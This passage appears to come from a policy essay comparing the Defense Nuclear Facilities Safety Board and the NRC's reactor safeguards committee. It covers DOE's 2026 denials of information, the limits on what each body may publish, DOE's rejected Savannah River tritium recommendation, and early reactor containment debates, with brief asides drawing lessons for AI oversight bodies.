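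The NNSA met with the staff twice, in January and February. On March 11, the day after the date on the memorandum, it paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. It had not announced a conclusion when the board wrote to Congress four months later, and the review could not go ahead.

The board uses the term "constructive denial" for requests that DOE has not refused but has delayed so long that the board treats them as refused. The statute does not use the term. Its rules on written notice and reports to Congress apply to requests that the Secretary "denies," so an official who never replies could avoid both. By using the label, the board brings these cases to Congress anyway. But the label reflects the board's own judgment, and DOE could answer that some of the requests are still under review. A fixed deadline, after which silence counted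 as refusal, would prevent that argument. An AI oversight body would need one as well, since a developer could stall in the same way.

The July list has 17 constructive denials, but events had already made two of them moot. Nine involve requests by the board's staff, including requests for access to Nevada databases and for a completed internal study of the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The rest mostly involve reporting requirements and promised safety work.

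DOE missed five new reporting requirements in the first half of 2026. One followed a formal investigation at Pantex, which the board opened after workers made allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe during work on them. The board identified 19 possible improvements and asked DOE to respond by April 15. Another required a yearly progress report on protecting workers at Savannah River's tritium plants from accidents such as a fire after an earthquake. DOE had supplied the previous year's report in May 2025, but it missed the April 2026 deadline and gave no explanation.

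DOE answered three reporting requirements during the six months, so it had not cut off all communication. But a reporting requirement's legal force made little difference when the Secretary chose not to reply.

### Does DOE have a legal case?

McConnell and Sosson made several arguments for withholding information, and the DNFSB answered most of them in its letter of April 29. Their broadest argument is that because the board may oversee only defense nuclear facilities, DOE may refuse a request that concerns anything else. The board replied that Congress authorized the board, not the Secretary, to judge what information is necessary.

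DOE is right that the board's authority has limits. The statute gives the board access for "its responsibilities under this subchapter," and a demand for submarine reactor designs would clearly go too far. DOE could also cite the disputed phrase about a person who does not need access and argue that nobody at the board needs information on matters outside its mission. But this reading would let the Secretary overrule the board whenever the two disagreed about the mission, leaving the words "as the Board considers necessary" with very little meaning. It also confuses the board's jurisdiction, which covers certain facilities, with the information the board needs to judge them, which may come from anywhere on a site.

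DOE's argument about drafts is weaker. McConnell and Sosson wrote that the board may examine only standards that are "currently applicable." The statute omits "currently" and directs the board to recommend changes to applicable standards. It also requires the board to review the design of new facilities before construction starts, so Congress plainly expected the board to look at plans as well as existing rules. Above all, Congress wrote the 2019 ban on publishing deliberative information after DOE had used the same argument in Order 140.1. DOE then accepted the board's access to deliberative information in Order 140.1A and in the 2022 agreement.

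The argument reflects a reasonable concern that officials may speak less frankly if outsiders are listening. Congress addressed this by requiring the board to keep the material confidential. Withholding drafts also harms safety. The board's staff asked DOE to provide, by December 18, 2025, a list of the regulations it might allow to expire. DOE never sent it. In May 2026, DOE issued a final rule that added expiry dates to several of its regulations, before the board had a chance to comment.

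The memorandum cites the sentence that excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's functions. It omits the next sentence, which entitles the board to any weapons information its functions require, so a blanket refusal of that information contradicts the statute. The board says it has never claimed to oversee weapon design, only the work of assembling, dismantling and testing weapons at DOE's plants.

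The Pantex testers are a closer case. They check parts of the weapon itself, so DOE could describe the review as one of weapon safety. The sentence on weapons information also lacks the words "as the Board considers necessary," which gives DOE a little more room to dispute what the board needs. But the board has the stronger argument here too, because Pantex relies on the testers as part of its own safety basis, and faulty equipment there could hurt the plant's workers and neighbors, whom the board exists to protect.

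McConnell and Sosson also told managers to protect the "Executive privileges of the President and the Secretary." Executive privilege allows a President, and in some cases other officials, to keep certain internal communications confidential. The April letter covered deliberative information but did not separately address presidential privilege. DOE may have a stronger case for withholding a small number of documents under this privilege, because some communications with a President have constitutional protection that a statute might not be able to remove. The privilege is a weak basis for withholding a site's weekly report or an engineer's review of an exemption. The board is also part of the executive branch, so giving it a document is quite different from giving one to Congress or a newspaper.

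Even if DOE were right about some requests, the memorandum's procedure would be hard to reconcile with "prompt" access, because it sends every doubtful request through headquarters and the lawyers with no deadline. The board's acting general counsel raised these objections with the general counsels of DOE and the NNSA on March 18 and asked for a meeting. By April 29 neither had replied.

### What can the board do about a refusal?

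By law the board decides what information it needs, but in practice whoever holds the documents decides, unless someone can force them to hand the documents over. The board used to take the rare refusals to the Secretary of Energy, which usually worked because both sides wanted to settle the matter. It did not work with Secretary Chris Wright, who did not answer the April letter even though the board had framed it as a binding reporting requirement.

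The subpoena is the only tool in the statute that the board can ask a court to enforce. Lee did not mention it in either the April letter or the July report, and it would be difficult to use. A subpoena has to be tied to a hearing, and the board has no clear chair, so it may have nobody entitled to sign one. The board would then have to ask a judge to enforce it. The Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court, and here both sides would be federal agencies. Judges may also be unwilling to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch.

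A subpoena to a contractor might avoid some of these problems. Contractors run both Pantex and Sandia, where the board's staff looked for 29 of the 33 documents on electrical testers. But the contractors work for DOE and would probably ask it for instructions.

This leaves Congress, which can hold hearings, restrict DOE's money or change the law. It responded to Order 140.1, but the amendments became law only 19 months later. Another amendment of the same kind would achieve less, since the statute already gives the board access to drafts and allows only two grounds for refusal. Congress would have to add something the law lacks, such as a deadline for answers, an independent referee for disputes about jurisdiction, or a clear right for the board to sue.

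Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps set DOE's budget, has called for "unobstructed safety oversight." *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a post by the campaign group SRS Watch, reproduces part of the Seattle Times report that quoted her. The report also noted that DOE had relaxed some of its safety standards in 2026, including limits on radiation exposure, while weapons production was speeding up.

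DOE has said little in public about the denials. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the July report, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). The board has stopped posting many of its routine technical reports while it works out with DOE how to screen them for sensitive material, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

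The dispute was still going on in late November 2026. At a briefing on November 12, the Arms Control Association linked the denials to a DOE program called Project Velocity, which it believes is meant to weaken safety rules and oversight in weapons production. On November 23, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The board's next report to Congress on denials is due by January 1, 2027.

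## What may they publish?

In 1956, a group of electric utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor, a fast breeder designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. It was far more complex than the reactors in earlier applications. The reactor safeguards committee told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate without endangering the public. According to a history of the committee in Nuclear News, it also doubted that the company could settle the safety questions on schedule, and it urged the AEC to expand its experiments on breeders.

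The AEC kept this report to itself, although the law required it to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed." The committee's members learned of the safety concerns during hearings. They also learned that the AEC's chairman planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony while his agency was still deciding whether to allow construction. The AEC would give them the report only if they kept it "administratively confidential." It refused to give the state of Michigan a copy because it considered the report an internal document.

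The AEC then granted the construction permit. The company had agreed to run tests on the questions the committee had raised, and the commissioners were more optimistic than the committee about the results. They put the word "conditional" in the permit to stress that the company would have to resolve the uncertainties before getting an operating license. The decision was defensible, since a reactor without fuel can't have a nuclear accident. But people in Detroit and Toledo had no way to judge it, because they couldn't read the advice the AEC had overruled.

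Labor unions challenged the permit, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1960 that the AEC needed a firmer finding of safety before construction began. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling seven to two in 1961, reasoning that the company still had to prove the reactor safe before running it. Justice William Douglas objected that the AEC would find it very hard to refuse an operating license once the company had spent millions on the plant.

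The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The accident hurt nobody, and the reactor ran again from 1970 until it closed for good in 1972. The committee had said that nobody knew enough to rule out a danger to the public, which was true in 1956 whatever happened later. It had never predicted a meltdown, so the accident does not prove that it was right.

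### How the reactor committee publishes

Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee's reports on license applications public. Under the Atomic Energy Act, each report also becomes part of the application's official record, except for anything classified. The same law required public hearings, where opponents of a plant could cite doubts from the committee's report and ask the AEC's staff to answer them.

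A 1964 report on a reactor proposed for Malibu, California, shows how frank the committee could be in public. Its consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach after a major earthquake. The committee wrote that it was "not prepared to resolve the conflicting opinions," and asked for more research. It still judged that the plant would be adequately protected if the company put the emergency power supply high enough, waterproofed it and made it large enough to run the cooling systems. Opponents later blocked the plant, largely over its earthquake design. The report contributed little to that, since its overall conclusion was favorable, but it let the public see that the consultants disagreed.

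The committee can also publish a general concern separately from its verdict on one reactor. In 1965, while reviewing the Dresden-2 plant in Illinois, members worried that the large steel pressure vessels around reactor cores might fail. They debated whether to raise this as a problem with Dresden-2 or with reactors in general, then wrote a favorable report on the plant and a separate letter about the vessels. This put the problem on record for the whole industry and allowed Dresden-2 to go ahead before anyone had resolved it.

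The committee still gives most of its advice in letters to the NRC's chair or senior manager. The NRC posts these letters on its website, along with transcripts of the committee's meetings. A 1972 law on federal advisory committees requires the committee to announce its meetings in advance and open them to the public, except for parts on subjects such as security or a company's trade secrets. Readers can therefore trace a concern from a member's question at a subcommittee meeting to the final letter, or see that the letter left it out.

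Members who disagree with a letter can attach comments under their own names. A committee that has to agree on a text tends to settle on mild wording, and one specialist's strong objection can easily disappear. A signed comment preserves the objection and lets the commissioners read the argument. It also makes the majority's advice easier to dismiss, because a commissioner who dislikes it can point out that the experts were divided.

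### The defense board's channels

The defense board's most formal publication is a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy. By statute, the board must first send the Secretary a draft with its supporting data and allow 30 days for comments, a step Congress added in 2013. The board then sends the final version, publishes it in the Federal Register, and invites the public to comment for another 30 days. The Secretary must publish a reply, and the public can comment on that too. If the danger is imminent or severe, the board skips the draft and publishes once the President has received the recommendation.

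The draft stage lets DOE correct mistakes before they become public, but it also gives officials a month to argue privately for softer wording. The final text can be very detailed. In its 2019 recommendation on the Savannah River tritium plants, printed in the Federal Register, the board questioned whether the site's fire department could handle a large accidental release of tritium, and whether the site could monitor a large number of people who might have taken in tritiated water vapor.

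The board must also report to Congress every year on how safety at the plants has improved, how much of the improvement is due to the board, and which problems remain. It can issue other unclassified reports whenever it likes.

Most of the DNFSB's published work is less formal. Its website carries letters to and from DOE, staff reports, testimony, and records of members' votes. Members can attach written comments to their votes, much as members of the reactor committee can add comments to a letter. The board has only one member left, so there is no other member to record a disagreement.

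A letter can put nearly as much technical detail on record as a recommendation. In *Savannah River National Laboratory Safety Basis Review*, DNFSB (2023) told William White, then head of DOE's cleanup office, that the laboratory had misclassified some of its fire protection equipment. The board asked him to describe the repairs and their schedule or explain why DOE thought none were needed. White's reply, the Department of Energy's *Actions and Timelines for the Savannah River National Laboratory Documented Safety Analysis*, is also public. He wrote that the contractor had drafted a revised safety analysis that dealt with three of the board's concerns, including the sprinkler system's boundaries and water supply.

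The resident inspectors' weekly reports are the most frequent publication. The inspectors wrote 249 of them in fiscal 2025, about 50 for each of their five sites, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. The reports are short and record small failures that would rarely justify a letter to the Secretary. For example, the DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026) describes renovation work in the Savannah River laboratory's glass shop. Somebody had removed several ceiling tiles, which disabled the fire suppression system, and the laboratory had not started the precautions its rules require in that case. Staff discovered the problem only because an employee had asked to work in the area.

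The monthly reports on the other sites are similar. The DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) covers a building where some structures did not meet DOE's earthquake standard. The contractor was considering whether to refine its calculations or strengthen the building. DOE's local office had also recently changed the definition of the site's boundary, and the board's staff asked whether this could lead to a different safety classification for the structures. This was a good question to ask in public, because changing the boundary does not make the building stronger.

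### What the board has to keep secret

The requirements to publish recommendations and replies don't apply to classified information. The Secretary's rules also limit publication of some unclassified nuclear information, such as details of a plant's design or security that could help a thief or saboteur. These restrictions are reasonable, but they give the department that runs the plants some control over what its reviewer can publish.

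Congress added a broader restriction in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The board may not publicly disclose information that DOE provides under its duty to cooperate if the law otherwise protects that information, "including deliberative process information."

The clause was part of a trade. The same act gave the board a firmer right to see DOE's plans while they were still drafts, and in return the board had to keep them confidential. Early access is valuable because changing a draft costs much less than changing a finished building. But the board could no longer warn the public about a bad proposal before DOE adopted it, when a warning would do the most good.

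The ban applies only to public disclosure, so the board can probably still describe a draft to members of Congress in confidence. It also covers only information the law already protects. Courts have generally treated deliberative information as opinions and advice, and have given plain facts much less protection. Under this reading, an inspector who sees a fire or finds that a sprinkler doesn't work can probably report it even if DOE is still deciding what to do.

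Documents about a plant's safety analysis are harder to categorize. In March 2026, inspectors at Los Alamos reported that the NNSA's local office had refused to agree to a contractor's analysis of fire hazards, partly because the analysis hadn't adequately identified them. DOE could call this an internal discussion about an unfinished document, and the inspectors could answer that the refusal was itself a decision. The statute doesn't define the term, so officials have wide latitude to argue against publishing something.

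The clause also sets no end date for the secrecy. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to federal records, an agency can't use this protection for records more than 25 years old, but that is little help to someone who works at the plant now. If a rule required the technical advice to be released soon after each decision, officials could still argue freely beforehand, and outsiders could check whether the decision followed the evidence.

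### The 2026 suspension

DOE officials had wanted less publicity well before 2026. In October 2017 Frank Klotz, who then led the NNSA, met with board members and proposed ending public access to the board's safety reports, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2017). The board kept publishing them.

In July 2026, the defense nuclear safety board said in a notice on its website that it was "not currently posting technical documents," including its weekly and monthly reports on the plants, while it worked with DOE on how to review documents for sensitive information. Exchange Monitor reported that the notice appeared beside a link to the board's July 10 report on DOE's refusals to give the board information, so that report was still available.

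The notice did not make clear whether DOE had demanded the pause or the board had chosen it. The review may have had a good reason, since a collection of reports on broken alarms and missing sprinklers could help someone plan an attack, even if each report seems harmless. But workers and neighbors need to know about the same weaknesses. DOE also has an interest in avoiding embarrassment, as AI companies do when they redact outside evaluations of their models, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive led to a deletion.

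Older material stayed online. In late July, the DNFSB's *Resident Inspector Weekly Report* archive page still listed reports from that spring. But the pause came at a bad time for anyone following events at Los Alamos, where a fire had broken out on June 15 in the building where workers handle plutonium.

Workers there had been heating a resin in a furnace inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. They left the room, as their permit allowed, and came back to smoke and flames. Nobody was hurt, and no contamination spread. Inspectors wrote in the DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week ending June 26 that most gloveboxes in the building lacked the automatic fire suppression that DOE's standards specify. Managers had decided around 2017 to rely on other precautions, which they were supposed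 to justify with a detailed fire hazard study.

The inspectors had counted four preventable glovebox fires since January 2023. In three of them, the laboratory had changed the work without doing a new study. This is serious because the laboratory had used those studies to justify going without the suppression systems. As of July 30, that report was still the latest available for Los Alamos, according to Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026), and nobody had published an explanation of the fire's cause.

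Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, a New Mexico campaign group, argued in *DOE Again Denies Access to DNFSB at Nuclear Weapons Facilities* (2026) that the public was "no longer informed" about possible safety problems at the plants. This was an exaggeration, as the group's own appeal pointed readers to a public webcast on August 13 in which the board's technical director, Jonathan Plaue, briefed New Mexico legislators. But one briefing is a poor substitute for weekly reports from each site.

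The suspension seems to have ended at least in part by autumn. On October 23, Exchange Monitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026) cited a September staff report on the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground disposal site in New Mexico. By late November, the board's homepage described its weekly and monthly reports with no notice of a pause. It is less clear whether the board has released everything it withheld over the summer, or whether the new review leads to more deletions than before.

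The board could stop posting these reports without violating its statute, which requires it to publish recommendations but does not mention weekly or monthly reports. People could still request unpublished reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but this can take months. Without a quorum, the board can't issue recommendations, so the public depends on reports that the board has no clear duty to publish.

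### What publicity does, and what it costs

An adviser who can't give orders needs someone else to act on the advice, and that person learns of it through publicity. In the Fermi case, the committee did not stop the reactor, but once Congress learned what the committee had written, it had a reason to change the law and the votes to do so.

Publishing reports also helps people who have no official power. After the June fire at Los Alamos, *Nuclear News* could go back through three years of weekly reports and describe the earlier fires one by one. No single report would have shown that the laboratory kept making the same mistake. Workers can also use the reports to find out whether a problem in their building has come up before.

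A more recent case is the fire at Savannah River's national laboratory on October 28, 2026, which led officials to declare an emergency and close the site's entrances. That evening, they said they had detected no contamination (Commander, 2026, *Savannah River Nuclear Site Fire*). The board's 2023 letter on the laboratory's fire protection and its March report on the glass shop were already public, and SRS Watch soon pointed to the board's warnings. By early December, SRS Watch had reported that the board had confirmed that the fire involved chemicals and nuclear materials, while DOE had stayed silent. This doesn't contradict the officials' first statement, since radioactive material can burn inside a building without leaving detectable contamination outside. It also doesn't show that the problems the board had described caused the fire or made it worse. But without the board's reports, the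 public would have known less about the fire and the laboratory's earlier problems.

Publicity has much less effect on an official who is willing to put up with it. The board's staff described DOE's refusals of access in the April report on Nevada, and the board listed them again in its July report to Congress. The July report drew press coverage and support from Senator Murray, but a board spokesperson said weeks later that DOE had still not responded. An unanswered letter embarrasses a Secretary only if Congress, the White House or voters care about it. The Fermi case went differently mostly because Congress used the insurance bill to force the AEC to act.

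The main argument against publishing is that people will tell an inspector less if they expect to read it on a website. An engineer may not want to admit a doubt that could embarrass the plant, and a manager may write a blander report. This is less of a problem for the reactor committee because a company that wants a license has to answer its questions, in public if necessary. Workers at the weapons plants aren't seeking a license, so the board depends more on their willingness to talk.

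This drawback is real but very hard to measure, since nobody can count the things people decided not to mention. The board's history suggests that it is often manageable. The board wrote in its July 2026 report that DOE and its contractors had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. During much of that time, its inspectors published weekly reports and its staff sat in on closed safety discussions, yet many people at the plants evidently kept talking to them.

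The board is still barred from publishing deliberative information, but this secrecy has not reliably given it access to that information, and DOE now refuses to share much of it.

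## What happens when their advice is rejected?

The Secretary of Energy may reject a formal recommendation from the defense board but must publish a response. The NRC has no legal duty to answer the reactor committee, but it can't license a power reactor until the committee has reported. DOE, by contrast, can keep building or running a weapons plant whatever the board recommends.

### The timetable for a recommendation

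The board sends most of its advice in letters, which DOE doesn't have to answer unless they contain a reporting requirement. But when the board issues a formal recommendation, DOE must write a public plan for whatever the Secretary accepts, according to DNFSB's *Agency Financial Report* (2026).

The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* sets a time limit for each step. The board sends the Secretary a draft, then publishes the final version. If the Secretary accepts it, the steps below follow.

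| Step | Time limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary comments on the draft | 30 days | As long as the board allows |
| Secretary accepts or rejects the published version | 45 days | Up to 45 days, if the board agrees |
| Secretary sends the board a plan | 90 days | 45 days, if the Secretary gives the board and Congress reasons |
| DOE completes the plan | One year | No maximum, but the Secretary must give Congress reasons and a completion date |

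If DOE uses all of its time, gets no extension, and the board publishes immediately, the limits add up to 30 + 45 + 90 + 365 = 530 days. The two fixed-length extensions bring the total to 620 days. The other two extensions have no limit, so the law sets no final deadline for DOE to fix a problem it has agreed to fix. In 2014 DOE accepted a recommendation on emergency preparedness and told the board almost at once that the work would take more than a year (Jacobson and Fletcher, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*, 2014).

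If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish it with reasons and send a report to six congressional committees. The law sets no deadline for the board's reply or for publishing the decision. Exchange Monitor described the report as an oversight tool, because Congress can't make DOE accept a recommendation it has rejected. Congress could still pass a law requiring the recommended repairs, but passing a law is difficult.

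After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary may still decide that it is impracticable because of the budget, or that carrying it out would affect DOE's ability to meet the yearly requirements for the nuclear stockpile. The Secretary must then report this to the President and the same committees, but the law doesn't specify what happens next.

### Emergencies and construction

A separate procedure applies when the board decides that a recommendation concerns an "imminent or severe threat to public health and safety." The board sends the recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy gives the President an opinion. The President then accepts or rejects the recommendation and tells Congress why.

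This procedure skips the draft, the 45-day wait and the second round, and it makes the President personally responsible for the decision. But the President has no deadline, and the plant doesn't have to stop work in the meantime. The President is also likely to rely on the Secretary's opinion, so a board that has failed to persuade the Secretary may not persuade the President either.

The ban on delaying construction is a stricter limit. The board keeps reviewing a new plant while DOE builds it, but DOE can keep building to a design the board wants to change. This gives DOE an advantage in any long argument, because each month of building makes the change more expensive.

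### Where the reactor committee's review fits

The reactor committee has no comparable timetable. An application to build or operate a power reactor has to wait for the committee's report, because a license issued without it could be challenged in court.

The wait gives the committee some influence over the company as well as the NRC. If members are unhappy with an answer about emergency cooling, for example, they can ask for more analysis before writing their letter. The company usually has money tied up in the project and wants to avoid both a delay and a critical letter that opponents could quote at a hearing.

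Once it has the report, the commission may disregard the advice, as the AEC did with the Fermi reactor in 1956. No law requires it to publish a reply or explain a disagreement to Congress. In practice, the NRC's senior manager, the executive director for operations, usually writes back to say which recommendations the staff accept, how they will act on them, and why they disagree with any others. These replies are public. If the committee is dissatisfied, it can write again or take the matter to the commissioners, who meet with it periodically.

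The executive order of May 2025 told the committee to concentrate on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy," but the NRC still counts reports on new reactors and reviews of proposed safety standards among the committee's minimum legal duties. A President can't cancel a duty that Congress wrote into law, though a shorter review may give the committee less time to find problems.

### How often has DOE refused?

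The Department of Energy's *Board Recommendations* page lists 63 recommendations, and DOE has closed all but three. The board issued the first in 1990, the year after it began work. It issued 31 in its first five years of making recommendations, but has issued only two since the start of 2020.

The list of the defense nuclear safety board's recommendations doesn't record how many the Department of Energy (DOE) rejected. Offenhauer found that Energy Secretaries accepted every recommendation in the board's first two decades and wrote a plan for each. According to SRS Watch's *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), the first one DOE rejected was Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium plants at Savannah River. DOE then rejected most of Recommendation 2020-1.

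An exact count would depend on what qualifies as a rejection. After its 2010 recommendation on mixing radioactive waste at Hanford, the board told DOE that it considered one part rejected because DOE had not committed to showing that operators could take representative samples. DOE replied that it did have plans for sampling.

The high acceptance rate partly reflects the board's influence, but it may also mean that the board avoided making recommendations it expected to be rejected. Accepted recommendations were not always carried out promptly. The Department of Energy's *About Board Recommendations*, an older page, lists 49 recommendations from 1990 to 2007, of which 13 were still open. The board issued only one recommendation in 2006 and 2007 combined, so at least 12 of those 13 dated from 2005 or earlier. DOE was therefore taking well over a year to complete some recommendations, even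 when relations were good.

### The tritium plants at Savannah River

Tritium gas does little harm to someone who breathes it in, because the body doesn't retain it. But in a fire, tritium combines with oxygen to form radioactive water vapor, which passes quickly through the lungs and skin. The vapor delivers a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher than the same amount of gas, according to DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019). Hundreds of people work in and around the Savannah River plants that process and store tritium.

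The site's own safety analysis included building-wide fires, explosions and dropped crane loads. Calculations from 2008 put the dose to workers near the buildings as high as 6,300 rem. The usual US limit for a nuclear worker is 5 rem a year. For people outside the site, the same calculations gave about 2 to 13 rem. Although DOE roughly halved the tritium allowed in the plants in 2011, newer methods raised the estimates, and in some scenarios the dose to nearby workers exceeded 18,000 rem.

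The board's staff calculated that a worker who took in enough tritiated water for a total dose of 750 rem would absorb, in about a month, a dose expected to kill half of the people exposed to it without medical treatment. At 18,000 rem, this would take about six hours. Doctors can flush tritium out by greatly increasing a patient's fluids, which might cut the total dose by 60 percent if they start early. That would still leave about 2,500 rem of a 6,300 rem dose.

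The chance of such an accident was very uncertain. DOE classed several of these accidents as "unlikely," meaning that each had a yearly probability, *p*, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Over a 50-year plant life, the probability that a given one happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, or between 0.5 percent and about 40 percent. The board acknowledged that it didn't have enough data to calculate the risk precisely, but concluded that the risk was large enough to require action.

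The site had not prepared for anything so serious. Its emergency planning documents included doses of up to 700 rem near the plants and 62 rem at a training center with a cafeteria, but the worst dose in its most challenging drills was below 5 rem. The site had never practiced evacuating many workers after a radioactive release, and had no guidance on when people should leave the area or stay indoors.

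The board asked DOE to reduce the danger quickly, for instance by keeping less tritium in the plants or fewer people near them, and to install lasting protection later. It also asked for a review of the emergency services. The board had particular reason to want a formal commitment, because since 1992 it had repeatedly persuaded DOE to add safety controls at these plants and DOE had later downgraded them.

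DOE asked for the extra 45 days and rejected the recommendation on September 10, 2019. At a public meeting in October, its representatives confirmed that some calculated doses exceeded 6,000 rem and did not dispute the board's technical analysis. The DNFSB (2019) reaffirmed the recommendation on December 5 and called the dispute a difference of judgment about what "adequate protection" means. DOE was counting on training, procedures and equipment that the plants' safety basis did not formally rely on. The board wanted DOE to add "credited" controls, which the safety basis does rely on and which must meet higher standards.

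NNSA administrator Lisa Gordon-Hagerty gave the final refusal on January 3, 2020, in a letter she signed on the Secretary's behalf (NNSA, 2020). The head of the agency that produces tritium was rejecting advice about the safety of producing it. She wrote that the high doses came from deliberately pessimistic calculations used to choose safety controls, and were not what DOE expected workers to receive. She judged the risk to workers to be no greater than ordinary industrial risks, and thought a formal response would duplicate improvements already under way.

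She was right that the calculations were not forecasts. They assumed very large fires, and a real fire might turn much less of the tritium into water. But even a tenth of 6,300 rem would be enough to kill some of the people exposed. Her argument also partly supports the board, because if the calculations are meant to show where better controls are needed, a result of several thousand rem is a reason to add them.

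DOE's argument about duplication is even weaker. If DOE was going to make the improvements anyway, accepting the recommendation would have added little to its burden. It would also have given the public a written plan and required DOE to explain long delays to Congress. The board made much the same argument in December, and it was a strong argument because DOE had a habit of downgrading earlier controls.

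The board also suspected that DOE had refused because most of the people in danger were workers, whom DOE had tried to exclude from the board's oversight through Order 140.1. Gordon-Hagerty denied that this had influenced the decision. Congress had settled the dispute over workers in the board's favor two weeks before the final refusal.

The Department of Energy (2020) published its decision and reasoning on June 11, 2020, exactly a year after the board issued the recommendation. Later that month, the board's staff criticized DOE's own safety measures for the plants, SRS Watch reported. In October 2023, the board used its binding powers to require a yearly progress report, in a letter to Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm (DNFSB, 2023).

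Work on the problem continued after the refusal. In a report to the board, Robbins (2025), then the acting head of the NNSA, described a new safety basis that took effect in October 2024. It added credited controls such as fire barriers, a fire damper for the tritium vault, and limits on combustible material there. The site had also filled its emergency planning jobs and run a mass casualty drill, although the drill did not strain its medical services as much as planned.

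The larger repairs were much further off. The NNSA expected to finish earthquake-resistant fire sprinklers in 2037, 18 years after the recommendation. An upgraded system to confine tritium during an earthquake was due in 2033. A replacement for the oldest plant had slipped to 2035 because the NNSA had moved money and staff to plutonium and uranium projects. The agency also had no ready solution to the risk that an earthquake would topple a ventilation stack onto the vault and start a fire.

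All these dates were provisional. Accepting the recommendation might not have made them earlier, since DOE would still have needed the money and could have extended the one-year limit. But DOE would have had to justify the delays to Congress. Instead, the board depended on DOE's yearly report, and DOE did not deliver the one due in April 2026. DOE still lists the rejected recommendation as open.

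### The safety rules

Recommendation 2020-1 concerned the rules for all of DOE's nuclear facilities. DOE was revising its main nuclear safety regulation, and the board wanted to keep some of the protections that the revision would weaken. One was the set of definitions that sort facilities into hazard categories by how much harm an accident could do. A facility's category affects how thoroughly a contractor must analyze its dangers.

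DOE rejected eight of the recommendation's 11 elements, according to Exchange Monitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg*. DOE had sent the board the "draft final" text of the new regulation only two days before its rejection letter, which left little time for the board to influence it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reaffirmed its recommendation, and DOE eventually wrote a plan for the part it accepted. Some of that work is still unfinished, including the safety order that DOE postponed in December 2024. According to the board, DOE delivered none of the work that was due or overdue in the first half of 2026 under its plans for open recommendations.

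The procedure does little when a Secretary accepts a recommendation but doesn't act on it. The Secretary must report the delay to Congress, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish that report. The broken promise also doesn't count as a rejection, so the board doesn't get a second round of the procedure. An official who wants to avoid a public argument can do so more easily by accepting a recommendation and letting the work fall behind than by refusing it.

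## Did the reactor committee make reactors safer?

The reactor committee had written more than 1,000 reports by the end of 1984. David Ward, its chairman at the time, wrote in his foreword to the NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) that some had been landmarks, most had been mundane, and a few might have been unwise. The committee's advice clearly changed the design of some reactors, but it is much harder to tell how many accidents those changes prevented, if any.

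### Molten fuel and the containment building

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water turns to steam and escapes, and the fuel melts unless emergency systems quickly replace the water. The fuel could then melt through the steel pressure vessel around the core and damage the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public.

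In the early 1960s the AEC's rules did not account for that last step. According to the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history by an adviser on the committee's staff, a company choosing a site had to assume that much of the core had melted and released half of its radioactive iodine into the containment building. But the company could also assume that the building would hold. By the middle of the decade companies were proposing much larger reactors, and the committee had begun to doubt that containment buildings would hold.

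The committee started with the pressure vessel. In a September 1961 letter, which the NRC has kept online, it asked for faster research on how radiation makes a vessel's steel brittle. Concern grew in 1964, when a very large heat exchanger failed during a manufacturer's test. In November 1965 the committee sent the AEC a general letter on vessels, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (ACRS, 1965), after separating the subject from its review of the Dresden-2 plant.

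Designers treated a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel as "incredible," so they did not build the containment to survive one. The committee agreed that a rupture was very unlikely, but it asked for better inspection of vessels and for future designs that could cope with a rupture. The containment would have to withstand the pressure and any flying metal, and the emergency cooling would have to work even if the vessel had moved. Members saw no undue hazard from the reactors of the day, but they expected these precautions to become more desirable as reactors grew larger and were built closer to cities.

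The next large application was for just such a reactor, Consolidated Edison's Indian Point 2, about 24 miles north of New York City. It was the biggest reactor anyone had yet submitted for a license. In its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966), the ACRS told the AEC that the emergency cooling systems needed more water flow. The company had argued that water beneath the reactor vessel would stop molten fuel from getting through its bottom. As a backup, it proposed a water-cooled steel tank under the vessel, and the committee asked to see the theory and experiments behind the design.

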